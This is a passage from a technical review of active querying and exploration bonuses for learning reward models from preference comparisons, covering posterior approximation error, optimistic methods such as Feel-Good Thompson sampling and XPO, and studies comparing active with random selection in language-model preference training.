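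Both methods are designed for misspecification, but they also partly protect against approximation error. In the maximin game, nature can change the distribution over rewards as well as the answers, so the game covers the case where a moderately wrong posterior is used as the prior. The tempered update limits the damage when overcounted answers have made the posterior too narrow.

These methods cannot prevent the main failure of active querying. Like the score of Go and Isaac, the maximin criterion cannot restore probability to anything the approximation has ruled out. If the approximation has collapsed B, questions about B score zero under both the maximin criterion and the Gibbs EIG. Worst-case scores also favour questions that remain informative even if the model is somewhat wrong, whereas protecting against collapse requires asking questions that look uninformative, in case they are not.

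### Setting the factor before any answers exist

Most methods for choosing $\omega$ need data, and an active learner starts without any. Barlas and colleagues advise a high $\omega$ when the prior may be poor and a low one when the prior is good but the answers may be contaminated. They used values from 0.2 to 1, which they chose knowing how much contamination each test contained. Abdulsamad and colleagues call the choice of $\omega$ subjective, like that of the prior, and leave open how to adjust it as answers come in.

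Approximation error is easier to measure in advance than misspecification, because the data can be simulated from the assumed model. An engineer can draw a reward function from the prior, simulate a person's answers, run the same approximation on them, and divide the squared error in each direction by the approximate posterior's variance in that direction. If the ratio averages 1 over many repetitions, the width is right. In the two-direction example, the average ratio would be 1 for A and 16 for B. Multiplying both variances by the mean of the two, 8.5, would leave the next question unchanged, but multiplying each by its own ratio would restore B's variance of 4 and the right ranking. The method assumes that the approximation errs on real answers as it does on simulated ones.

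Multiplying by a factor can't restore a variance that has collapsed to zero, so the system needs a floor. If it treats every variance below 0.1 as 0.1, A's variance falls to the same level as B's after nine questions about A, even if B's variance collapses again at every refit. From then on the two directions tie, and breaking ties at random sends half the questions to B. Someone has to list the directions the floor applies to, which is easy with two directions and hard in a neural network.

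Ensembles need extra care because "recalibrating" one can either shrink or widen the disagreement between its members. Suppose one reward model gives an option a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 40%, for an EIG of 0.020 nats. Flattening each model's predictions with a temperature of 2, a common fix for overconfident classifiers, moves them to 55% and 45% and cuts the EIG to 0.005. Doubling each model's distance from the ensemble's average reward difference moves them to 69% and 31% and raises the EIG to 0.076. Only the second operation widens the reward posterior. Flattening worked in Uncertainty Herding because that method scores total uncertainty, which flattening raises. Applied before a BALD score, it would make the ensemble look more certain about the reward. Even widening the posterior only enlarges existing disagreements, and adds none in directions where all the members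 agree.

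## Adding optimistic exploration bonuses

Tempering and inflation fail when an approximation has collapsed a direction's variance to zero, but a system can still add a bonus to each question's score. The idea comes from bandit problems, where researchers call it optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner judges each action by how good it could plausibly be, then either earns a large reward or gets data that correct its estimate.

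### Upper-confidence scores

An upper-confidence score is the estimated reward plus a multiple of the uncertainty about it. When rewards are linear in known features, the LinUCB algorithm scores an action with feature vector $x$ by

$$x^\top\hat\theta + k\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}, \qquad V = I + \sum_{s} x_s x_s^\top$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of estimated weights, $k$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $V$ records the feature vectors $x_s$ of past actions. A unit feature vector gets a bonus of $k$ in a direction the learner has never tried, and $k/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ tries in that direction. Bayesian versions score each action by an upper quantile of its posterior reward. For a Gaussian, the 95th percentile is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations.

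Adding the uncertainty directly avoids the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the regret of inflated Thompson sampling, because a quantile uses only the spread along the action being scored. Huang and colleagues prove that for linear bandits with Gaussian posteriors, the quantile rule's regret grows like $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The rule also did better than Thompson sampling in most of their simulations, which had 5 to 20 weights.

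### Bonuses from the posterior and bonuses from counts

A system for learning a reward function can add the exploration bonus to a query's expected information gain (EIG) instead of to the estimated reward. Whether this protects the queries against errors in the approximate posterior depends on how the system computes the bonus.

In the two-direction example, a bonus proportional to the posterior standard deviation doesn't change the order of the questions, because the EIG and the standard deviation both rise with the variance. Under the wrong posterior, the system still asks about A three times before the two directions tie, however large the bonus. If the approximation has collapsed B's variance to zero, B's bonus is also zero.

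A count-based bonus avoids this error because it doesn't use the posterior. Let the bonus be $0.5/\sqrt{1+n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the system has asked about that direction. This is the LinUCB bonus with $k = 0.5$. Under the wrong posterior, A scores $0.347 + 0.5 = 0.847$ and B scores $0.112 + 0.5 = 0.612$, so the system asks about A first. A's score then drops to $0.203 + 0.354 = 0.556$, so the system asks about B second. The system gathers 1.354 nats from three questions, compared with 0.693 without the bonus.

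The count bonus also works when the approximation collapses B's variance at every refit, although the first question about B then comes third.

| Answers | Cost of the count bonus if the posterior is right (nats) | Protection if B collapses at every refit (nats) | Protection from 20% random queries (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.661 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0 | 1.214 | 0.610 |
| 21 | 0 | 1.522 | 0.944 |

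The bonus loses no information here because the exact greedy policy already alternates between the directions, and the bonus favours the one with fewer questions. It does lose information when a direction is already well known from a source other than answers. Suppose prior knowledge gives A a variance of 0.01 before the system has asked anything. The count bonus treats A as unexplored, so the system asks its third question about A, and the three questions yield 1.104 nats instead of 1.282.

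The loss is larger with many such directions. In the earlier case of 10 uncertain directions and 90 settled ones, if all counts start at zero, the system gathers 11.4 nats from 100 questions with the bonus and 18.6 without it. A bonus a tenth as large would avoid this loss, but in the two-direction example with B collapsed, the system would not ask about B until the 14th question.

Counting is harder with chatbot replies because they rarely recur word for word, so a raw count would be zero for almost every comparison. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies counts to language-model training. One way to count is to use the matrix $V$, which tracks how often past comparisons covered each direction in feature space, but the protection then depends on the features, as it did with distance rules.

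Computing $V^{-1}$ is slow for a large matrix, and approximating it can also introduce error. Huang and colleagues tested a shortcut that inverts only the diagonal. In the earlier example with correlated weights for length and formality, this shortcut gives both comparisons the same bonus, which is the mean-field error. The shortcut hardly affected regret in their simulations, but they drew the features independently at random, so $V$ was probably close to diagonal.

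### Feel-Good Thompson sampling

Optimism can also go into the posterior itself. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, changes the loss that each observation contributes to the posterior. For a reward function $\theta$, a situation $x$, an action $a$ and an observed reward $r$, the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, a, r) = \eta\,\big(f(\theta,x,a) - r\big)^2 - \lambda \min\big(b,\ f(\theta,x)\big)$$

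Here $f(\theta,x,a)$ is the reward that $\theta$ predicts for the action, and $f(\theta,x)$ is the highest reward it predicts for any action in that situation. The posterior density is proportional to the prior times $e^{-L}$ for every past round. Three parameters control it:

- $\eta$ sets how much a poor fit to the observed rewards counts. It corresponds to Gaussian noise of variance $1/(2\eta)$.
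- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the optimism. At $\lambda = 0$ the algorithm is ordinary Thompson sampling.
- $b$ caps the bonus, so a reward function gains nothing by predicting absurdly high rewards.

Zhang motivates the change with a problem that ordinary Thompson sampling handles badly even with an exact posterior. There are two actions and $N$ candidate reward functions. Every candidate gives action 1 a reward of 0.5. The true one gives action 2 a reward of 1, while the others give it at most 0.4. The learner takes action 2 only when it samples the true function, which has probability $1/N$. Otherwise it takes action 1 and learns nothing, because every candidate gives that action the same reward. Its expected regret after $T$ rounds is at least $0.5\,T(1-1/N)^T$, which is about 184 for 1,000 candidates and 1,000 rounds.

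The Feel-Good term breaks the deadlock by favoring the true function, which predicts a best reward of 1, over the others, which predict 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the true function's odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.05}$ per round, even if the learner takes only action 1. After 138 rounds, the learner is as likely to sample the true function as all the others combined. Zhang proves that under exact sampling, the algorithm's regret matches the best possible rate for problems with finitely many actions and grows like $d\sqrt T$ for linear bandits.

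A system that maximises EIG wouldn't need this help. The candidates all predict the same reward for action 1, so the system would give that action a score of zero and try action 2 immediately.

The Feel-Good term also does little to steer questions towards uncertain directions. In the tempering example, the single reward weight has a centre of 0.80 and a variance of 0.20 after four answers. If that weight is also the reward of the only action, the term with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds $4 \times 0.5 \times \theta$ to the log-density as long as the cap doesn't bind, which moves the centre to 1.20 and leaves the variance at 0.20. When answers are numbers with Gaussian noise, EIG depends only on the variance, so the bonus doesn't change it. With several actions, the highest predicted reward is no longer linear in the weights, so the variance can change too.

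A constant $\lambda$ also leaves a lasting bias. As answers accumulate, the shift approaches $\lambda$ times the noise variance, which is 0.5 here. Zhang suggests that starting with a large $\lambda$ and decaying it to zero would work better, but analyses only the constant version.

### What the bonus did with approximate sampling

Zhang's theory assumes exact sampling from the posterior. To test what happens without exact sampling, Anand and Liaw (2025) used several Markov chain Monte Carlo methods in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*. The simplest was Langevin sampling, which takes gradient steps with added noise. Its finite step size biases the samples, and a variant called MALA removes the bias with an accept-or-reject test.

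In their linear bandit, the learner had five actions and 20 unknown weights, and played 10,000 rounds. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of total regret over 10 runs.

| Strength of the bonus, $\lambda$ | Langevin | MALA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 ± 9.5 | 61.3 ± 26.6 |
| 0.01 | 62.7 ± 12.0 | 62.7 ± 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 50.8 ± 15.8 | 63.7 ± 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 235.8 ± 185.8 | 212.8 ± 170.0 |
| 1.0 | 612.7 ± 340.4 | 528.3 ± 377.2 |

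The improvement from 62.6 to 50.8 is about two standard errors and is the best result in a sweep over four strengths and six samplers, so it could easily be chance. The harm at $\lambda = 1$ is much clearer, since regret rises almost tenfold under Langevin sampling.

These tables are less favourable to Feel-Good sampling than the abstract, which states that it generally outperforms ordinary Thompson sampling in linear and logistic bandits. The main comparison, at $\lambda = 0.5$, covers five samplers in four linear or logistic settings, and the bonus lowered average regret in only one of the 20 combinations of sampler and setting. That was in a logistic bandit, where regret fell from 202.7 to 184.8, with standard deviations of about 40.

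The abstract also suggests that larger bonuses help when posterior samples are accurate. But MALA is the more accurate of the two samplers above, and its average regret rose with each increase in $\lambda$. The text calls a smoothed version of the bonus at $\lambda = 0.01$ a significant improvement, with a regret of 56.2 ± 2.8. However, the table gives the spread as 22.8, which makes the difference from 61.3 unremarkable.

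In the same bandit, LinUCB had a regret of 73.0 and epsilon-greedy had 19,879. Thompson sampling from the exact Gaussian posterior had a regret of 114.7, more than the approximate Langevin version, so low regret is poor evidence of an accurate posterior.

The ranking was very different when Anand and Liaw used neural networks on six classification tasks. They averaged results over five runs of 10,000 to 15,000 rounds each.

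| Task | Langevin, no bonus | Langevin, Feel-Good bonus | Neural epsilon-greedy | NeuralUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 ± 37 | 3,505 ± 2,258 | 2,658 ± 363 | 2,444 ± 160 |
| Covertype | 7,594 ± 892 | 7,568 ± 455 | 4,629 ± 132 | 4,798 ± 102 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 ± 41 | 2,198 ± 168 | 2,005 ± 54 | 2,112 ± 17 |
| Mushroom | 351 ± 54 | 435 ± 120 | 154 ± 34 | 214 ± 127 |
| Shuttle | 210 ± 49 | 214 ± 52 | 372 ± 426 | 2,981 ± 4,226 |
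| MNIST | 1,706 ± 554 | 2,882 ± 1,495 | 1,905 ± 379 | 1,719 ± 272 |

The bonus raised average regret on four tasks and lowered it by about 1% or less on the other two. On MNIST it added 1,176, but the exact size of the harm is uncertain because there were five runs and their results varied widely. The Adult figures are consistent with four ordinary runs of about 2,500 and one failed run of about 7,500. If so, the risk is that a run occasionally fails, which an engineer might not see in a single trial.

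Epsilon-greedy had the lowest regret on three tasks. It also lost less reward than Langevin sampling without a bonus in the last 500 rounds of five of the six tasks, which better measure what a learner has learned. Anand and Liaw suggest that noisy training already makes neural networks explore, so a small share of random choices is enough and optimism pushes samples away from plausible reward functions. Their explanation fits the results, but a badly chosen $\lambda$ would produce a similar pattern.

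NeuralUCB computes its bonus from the last-layer features of past actions, so it is the closest of these methods to a count. Anand and Liaw expect such a bonus to be far less sensitive to a wrong posterior than sampling over the whole network. NeuralUCB did well on five tasks, but its average on Shuttle was 14 times that of plain Langevin sampling, possibly in part because its features change during training.

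### A quantile rule for posteriors with bounded error

*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) gives the best guarantee for optimism with a wrong posterior. It is the later version of the quantile work discussed under forced exploration. Its Enhanced Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound algorithm raises the quantile to allow for approximation error.

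Let $\Pi$ be the exact posterior for one action's mean reward and $Q$ the approximation. The algorithm needs two limits to hold for every action in every round:

$$D_{\alpha_1}(Q,\Pi) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ with } \alpha_1 > 1, \qquad D_{\alpha_2}(Q,\Pi) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ with } \alpha_2 < 0$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ can be any finite number. The condition on $\alpha_1$ stops $Q$ from adding much probability where $\Pi$ has almost none, and the condition on $\alpha_2$ stops $Q$ from missing much of what $\Pi$ covers. For yes-or-no rewards, the regret then grows like $\ln T$, the best possible rate.

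The case $\alpha_2 = -1$ shows how the correction works. With densities $\pi$ and $\varrho$ for $\Pi$ and $Q$, the condition says that $\int \pi^2/\varrho$ is at most $1 + 2\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the probabilities of a reward above any level $u$ satisfy

$$\Pi(\text{above } u) \le \sqrt{(1+2\varepsilon)\; Q(\text{above } u)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, if draws from the approximate posterior $Q$ exceed a level 1% of the time, draws from the exact posterior $\Pi$ may exceed it 17% of the time. The 99th percentile of $Q$ may therefore be only the 83rd percentile of $\Pi$, which is not optimistic enough. Draws from $\Pi$ exceed the 99.99th percentile of $Q$ at most 1.7% of the time. The algorithm therefore uses the quantile $1 - 1/t^2$ of $Q$ in round $t$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, instead of the ordinary $1 - 1/t$. In general, the exponent of $t$ is $1 + 1/|\alpha_2|$.

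Approximation error still increases the constant. With $\alpha_1 = 2$ and $\alpha_2 = -1$, the theorem allows about four times as many tries of a worse action as under exact inference.

The correction amounts to inflating the posterior. In the simulation by Phan and colleagues, a Gaussian approximation has a standard deviation 0.3 times the correct value. The second divergence is then finite only if $|\alpha_2|$ is below about 0.1, so the exponent has to be at least 11. Far out in a Gaussian tail, raising the exponent from 1 to 11 moves the quantile about 3.3 times as far from the mean, which cancels the factor of 0.3. To choose the exponent, the engineer needs to know roughly how much too narrow the approximate posterior is, and inflating the posterior directly has the same difficulty.

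Limiting one divergence alone can leave Thompson sampling with linear regret, and it isn't enough for quantile rules either. Suppose the approximation moves 1% of the worse action's probability to the highest possible reward. This adds at most 0.01 nats to $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$. But once the quantile passes 99%, at round 100 for the level $1 - 1/t$, the worse action always gets the top score. The condition on $\alpha_1$ rules this out, because the divergence it bounds would grow without limit as $\Pi$ became certain that the reward was lower.

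When Huang and colleagues simulated such worst cases, with mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, the algorithm switched permanently to the worse action after 100, 200 or 333 rounds. They also tested milder errors by mixing the exact posterior with one that counted every answer as half an answer or as two. The enhanced rule consistently had lower regret than both the ordinary quantile rule and Thompson sampling. These milder errors still let the posterior narrow around the truth as answers accumulate.

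With these two actions, a learner with optimal regret tries the worse one only about 27 times in 10,000 rounds, so it learns little about that action.

### Optimism in language-model training

Some recent work builds optimism into preference training without computing a posterior. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta \ln[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ as the reward of reply $y$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the starting model. A small $\beta$ lets the trained model move far from the starting model.

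In online DPO, the model generates new replies as it trains, and people or another model compare them. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because a reply gets feedback only if the model produces it. The paper proves that this can fail even with only two possible replies. If the starting model almost never gives the better one, the model can remain clearly suboptimal for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of training, or about 134,000 when $\beta = 0.01$.

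Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\alpha\sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde y_i) \;+\; \text{DPO loss}$$

The $\tilde y_i$ are replies from the starting model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Minimising the new term lowers the probability of those replies and shifts it to others. This is optimistic because, for the ideal model, $\beta\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ equals the reward of $y$ minus the value the model can achieve overall. Giving ordinary replies a low probability therefore amounts to assuming that much better ones exist.

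XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best model. The coefficient $C$ measures how hard it is to cover the replies of all candidate models with one distribution, and it is at most 2 in the two-reply example. The guarantee still requires far more comparisons than is practical, because the error bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of rewards, which is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. In a preliminary experiment, XPO used significantly less preference data to match DPO methods with passive or heuristic exploration.

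Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) independently derived a similar term in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their method, SELM, searches for a reward function that fits the comparisons and gives some reply a very high reward. If two reward functions fit equally well, it selects the one with the higher maximum reward. Feedback on the reply that receives this reward then shows whether the optimism was justified. SELM doesn't estimate uncertainty or need an ensemble.

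SELM raised the win rates of two models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, by 16.2 and 11.8 percentage points over the same models before this training. These gains therefore include the effect of the preference training itself. SELM also beat iterative DPO in head-to-head tests, and that comparison isolates the effect of optimism.

### High reward and high information

XPO and SELM favour replies that might be very good, while maximising EIG favours comparisons with uncertain answers. These criteria can select different questions even when the posterior is correct. In the two-direction example, suppose the exact posterior has means of 3 for A and −1 for B, with the usual variances of 1 and 4. An upper-confidence rule that adds one standard deviation to the mean scores A at 4 and B at 1, so it selects A, although B has more than twice the EIG.

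If A's estimated mean stays near 3, this rule never selects a question about B. Its first three questions yield 0.693 nats, compared with 1.445 for greedy EIG. Choosing questions to maximize reward under the correct posterior therefore loses as much information here as choosing them to maximize information under the wrong one. With a quantile that rises as $1 - 1/t$, the rule selects B after about 60 questions about A.

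These methods also lose information through how they form pairs. XPO compares each new reply with one from the starting model, and SELM keeps the best and worst of three. As training succeeds, the winner becomes easier to predict. With a probit response curve and a variance of 0.5 for the reward difference, a comparison with a predicted difference of 2 has an EIG of 0.039 nats, compared with 0.119 nats for a near-tie. Comparing two promising new replies would produce more near-ties. But Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both replies from the current model can make the algorithm explore too little when $\beta$ is small, even if the starting model covers the good replies well.

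Losing information about bad replies may not matter to someone who only wants a better chatbot. Optimism also collects labels on the unusual, high-scoring replies that training pushes a model towards, where Liu and colleagues warned that a learned reward is least reliable. An engineer who needs an accurate reward for other uses, such as screening out bad replies, has more reason to add a count bonus to the EIG.

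## Whether active querying beats random querying in language-model preference data

A defence is only worth its cost if active querying has an advantage to protect. That advantage is the extra information that the undefended policy $g$ gathers from the exact posterior, compared with a policy $u$ that draws every question at random:

$$\text{advantage} = G_T(g, p) - G_T(u, p)$$

Ignoring the posterior altogether is the most extreme defence, and it gives up whatever efficiency active querying gains over random querying. If that gain is close to zero, an engineer should ask random questions and needs no defence.

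The size of active querying's advantage over random querying depends on the pool. In the two-direction example, where half of the comparisons are about B, the advantage is 0.149 nats after three answers and 0.023 after 21, less than 1% of the total. If 1% of the comparisons are about B, the advantage is 1.40 nats after 21 answers, or 45% of the total.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large reward model, so experiments compare random querying with active methods that can run without it. They also measure accuracy or win rates, which don't convert into nats of information. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats lowering the final loss and gaining information as separate goals, and notes that BALD is optimal only for gaining information, and only for one label in one round.

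### An ensemble that did not beat random

Gleave and Irving (2022) reported the early negative result in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They made several copies of a 417-million-parameter language model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each whole network on a random half of the labels. They used the Reddit summaries on which Melo and colleagues later tested BAL-PM. The system chose each new comparison to label from 16 drawn at random, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

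They tried three ways of picking from the 16: choosing the comparison with the least confident prediction, Thompson sampling, and choosing the comparison on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. None did significantly better than random selection on either Reddit posts or news articles.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels and drew new labels from its predictions, so they knew the true probability of every answer. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They concluded that poor uncertainty estimates were largely the cause, and suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

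However, a correlation of 0.36 doesn't by itself show that the posterior was bad, because even an exact posterior predicts only the typical size of an error. Suppose every error is a Gaussian draw with the variance that the posterior assigns, and the logarithm of that variance has a standard deviation of 1 across comparisons. The log variance and the log squared error then have a correlation of only 0.41. If the system estimates each variance from three posterior samples, the correlation falls to 0.25, and with 42 samples it is 0.40. The standard deviation of 1 is a guess, so this calculation doesn't show that the ensemble was good, but a good posterior could have produced similar figures.

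The experiment may also have been too small to detect a useful saving. With all 92,858 labels, the same model reached 61.8% accuracy, with a margin of error of 3 points over five runs. The full set is 4.5 doublings from 4,096 labels, so even if the model was still at chance at that point, it gained only 2.6 points per doubling on average. At that rate, a method that saved a third of the labels, as BAL-PM did on Reddit posts, would raise accuracy by about 1.5 points, which could easily go undetected in five runs.

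### Online training with several judges

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. A selection rule picked pairs of the model's own replies to each prompt, and an automatic judge chose the winner of each pair. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. Training aimed at harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following, with three runs per combination.

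The active rule first picks the prompts on which the model's replies have the highest entropy, then picks from those the reply pairs whose DPO-assigned rewards differ most. Because the rule has no reward posterior, the study tests one form of active selection but provides no evidence about posterior error.

The second step also conflicts with EIG, because it favors pairs with a large reward difference, which usually have predictable answers. *CoAct* (2026) cites the same earlier work for a rule that picks the least certain pairs, so papers differ on which pairs the rule should favor.

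The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained model's reply to the starting model's. This table counts the combinations of model and task in which active selection had the higher average.

| Judge | Combinations | Active selection higher | Active minus random, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | +0.3 to +21.0 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | −36.8 to +22.8 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | −20.5 to +18.9 |
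| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | −18.7 to −3.4 |

Oh and colleagues summarise this as little or no benefit from active selection. That is fair overall but overstates how well active selection did with the GPT-5 judges, where random selection won every time. On general instruction following, the actively trained models won only 49% to 52% of comparisons with the models they started from, so training had achieved almost nothing by that measure.

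The large gains for active selection mostly reflect failures of random selection. All four gains above 10 points occurred where at least one random run seems to have collapsed, with the model losing much of its general ability while learning to produce replies the judge scored highly. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the model ended up giving only empty replies, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

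The clearest evidence for active selection comes from Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell with random selection, by 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa, but hardly changed with active selection. The 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is consistent with two runs with little change and one that fell by about 28 points.

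But active selection didn't reliably prevent collapses. If a standard deviation above 10 points indicates a collapsed run, random selection had collapses in six of the 27 combinations and active selection had them in three. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge on general instructions, only active selection collapsed. With so few runs, the difference between six and three could be due to chance.

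Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds against 9. Both figures include the training updates, so the selection step alone grew by an even larger factor. This is a serious drawback when the judge is another model. It matters less with human annotators. Gleave and Irving assume each comparison takes a person about five minutes, so saving one label per cycle would more than make up for the extra 172 seconds.

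### A rule that looks for near-ties

Zhao and Jun provide the best theoretical case that active querying can beat random querying. Their aim is to identify the preferred reply in every pair, assuming a linear reward and Bradley-Terry answers. Let $z$ be the difference between the feature vectors of two replies, $\theta^*$ the true reward weights, and $\lambda$ the share of labels given to each pair. The difficulty of a pool is

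$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda, \theta^*)^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta^*)^2}$$

where $H$ is the Fisher information that one label provides on average under the allocation $\lambda$. The numerator measures how uncertain the estimated reward difference is, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The best allocation makes the hardest pair as easy as possible.

Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, their algorithm identifies every winner correctly after a number of labels proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors and some added terms. The bound is "instance-dependent", meaning it depends on the actual pool and reward rather than the worst possible ones. They also prove a lower bound that holds for every algorithm and matches the $\rho^*$ term up to logarithms and a constant. The constant is modest if no answer is too predictable. For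 example, a 90-to-10 split in the most lopsided pair contributes a factor of about 1.4.

An active rule can save labels by concentrating them on near-ties. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each about a different feature, and every reward difference is 1 except for one near-tie with a difference of $\varepsilon$. A G-optimal design and random querying both spread labels roughly evenly, so they need on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to settle the near-tie. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule selects the pair for which the confidence width minus the estimated reward difference is largest, and needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

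With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage disappears when $\varepsilon = 1$ and is largest when the near-tie is closest, which is when choosing the wrong winner does the least harm.

The constants in the bound make it useless for planning a label budget. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, the theoretical algorithm would need more than four million labels for its warm-up alone to keep the chance of error at 5%, while the practical version used 75.

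Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained a linear reward on features from a frozen language model, using human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and collected 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, rewards learned from the greedy rule's queries predicted held-out preferences more accurately than rewards learned from random queries or from four other active methods. They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two separate reward models rated the replies picked with the greedy rule's rewards above those of all five alternatives at three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

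The rule uses confidence widths from the Fisher information rather than a full posterior. For a linear reward, these widths are similar to those from a Laplace approximation, but Zhao and Jun don't compare them with the exact posterior. Keeping the language model frozen makes uncertainty much easier to estimate than in Gleave and Irving's fully fine-tuned networks.

### Choosing between a model's own replies

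*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model together. The language model generated 16 replies to each prompt, and the researchers selected the pair whose predicted winner varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model. Each member of the ensemble included a random network that training never changed, which helps keep the members' predictions different where there are few labels. This addresses the similarity that Gleave and Irving suspected among the members of their own ensemble.

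With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction doesn't isolate the effect of active querying, because the offline method also differed in collecting all its replies from the starting model. The better control is an online version that picks two of the 16 replies at random to compare. It did much better than offline training, and active selection did better still. The headline 1,000-fold reduction is an extrapolation to a million labels.

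The paper's examples suggest why choosing the pair helps. When asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the model produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between these replies reveals almost nothing about which answer is right, and random selection will sometimes offer such a pair. The active rule instead chose a pair that disagreed, "positive" and "Neutral."

The evidence has two limits. The labels came from a simulated rater that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the assumed model of how people answer was correct. Asghari and colleagues also measured win rates but did not compare the ensemble's uncertainty with that of a more accurate posterior, so the gain doesn't show how accurate the posterior has to be for active querying to help.

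### The same rule with five posteriors

Zhou and Biyik come closest to testing that, though on simulated robots instead of language models. They used the same EIG rule with five approximate posteriors and compared each with random querying over 60 questions, on 12 tasks. Their score is higher when a model predicts held-out answers well throughout the run. The table gives each average relative to their own method with active querying, calculated from the differences they report.

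| Approximate posterior | Active | Random | Active minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian in a parameter subspace (their method) | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| MCMC on the last layer | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Laplace | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 |

The two methods that predicted best gained little from active querying, and the gain for the best one was not statistically significant. The ensemble gained by far the most, but even with active querying it did worse than the subspace method with random querying, so the inference method mattered more than how the queries were chosen.

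This doesn't show that a better posterior makes active querying less useful. Each approximation both selected the questions and made the final predictions, and a method that predicts well from answers to random questions has less room to improve. Its score is also weak evidence of whether it ranks questions correctly.

### Three explanations for a null result

Active querying may fail to beat random querying because the posterior is poor, the batches are redundant, or random pairs are already informative. Defending against posterior errors can help in the first case, and choosing more diverse batches can help in the second. In the third case, the engineer should query at random.

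The posteriors may well be poor, but this is hard to confirm. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that most studies of uncertain reward models adopt one method without systematically comparing it with others. In comparing methods, it found that the language model's size and initialization mattered most, and that earlier work would often have done better with a model already tuned to predict rewards. But it scores methods by accuracy and calibration, not by how well they estimate EIG.

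Redundancy could explain the failure of plain BALD on the Reddit data, where its batches kept repeating the same prompts. It explains Gleave and Irving's result much less well, because their system chose each label from a fresh random group of 16, which prevents selection from concentrating heavily on a few prompts. Asghari and colleagues avoided such repetition by using each prompt only once. Redundancy can still arise without repeated prompts. In Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, a rule that selected only near-ties chose pairs sharing one direction and did much worse than the other methods.

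Oh and colleagues favour the third explanation, arguing that a capable model's own replies already provide good comparisons. The Chatbot Arena simulations, where random pairs needed only 5% to 54% more votes than adaptive ones, are consistent with this view. But Asghari and colleagues also drew pairs from the model's own replies and found that selection helped. The results may differ because one study's rule selects for predictable pairs and the other's for disagreement. A badly chosen rule probably explains Oh and colleagues' result better than any of the three explanations.

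Noisy answers can also make an advantage of active querying harder to detect. According to *ActiveDPO*, active methods should perform similarly on very noisy data. Suppose two equally likely reward functions give a response a 90% and a 10% chance of being preferred. The EIG of the comparison is 0.368 nats, but it falls to 0.046 if those chances are 65% and 35%. Active querying could still save the same fraction of labels, but an experiment would need many more labels to detect the saving.

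### An experiment that would separate them

The clearest test would use the same EIG rule with posteriors of varying accuracy. With a linear reward on frozen features, a long MCMC run can come close to the exact posterior. The experimenter would generate answers from a known linear reward fitted to human data, which removes misspecification and allows each run to be scored against the true reward. The rule would choose questions using the near-exact posterior, mean-field and small-ensemble approximations, and a posterior whose variance is collapsed in some directions. Every run, including one with randomly chosen questions, would use the near-exact posterior to fit its final reward, so that only the questions differed.

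Running each version with one question at a time and again with large batches would give different results under each explanation:

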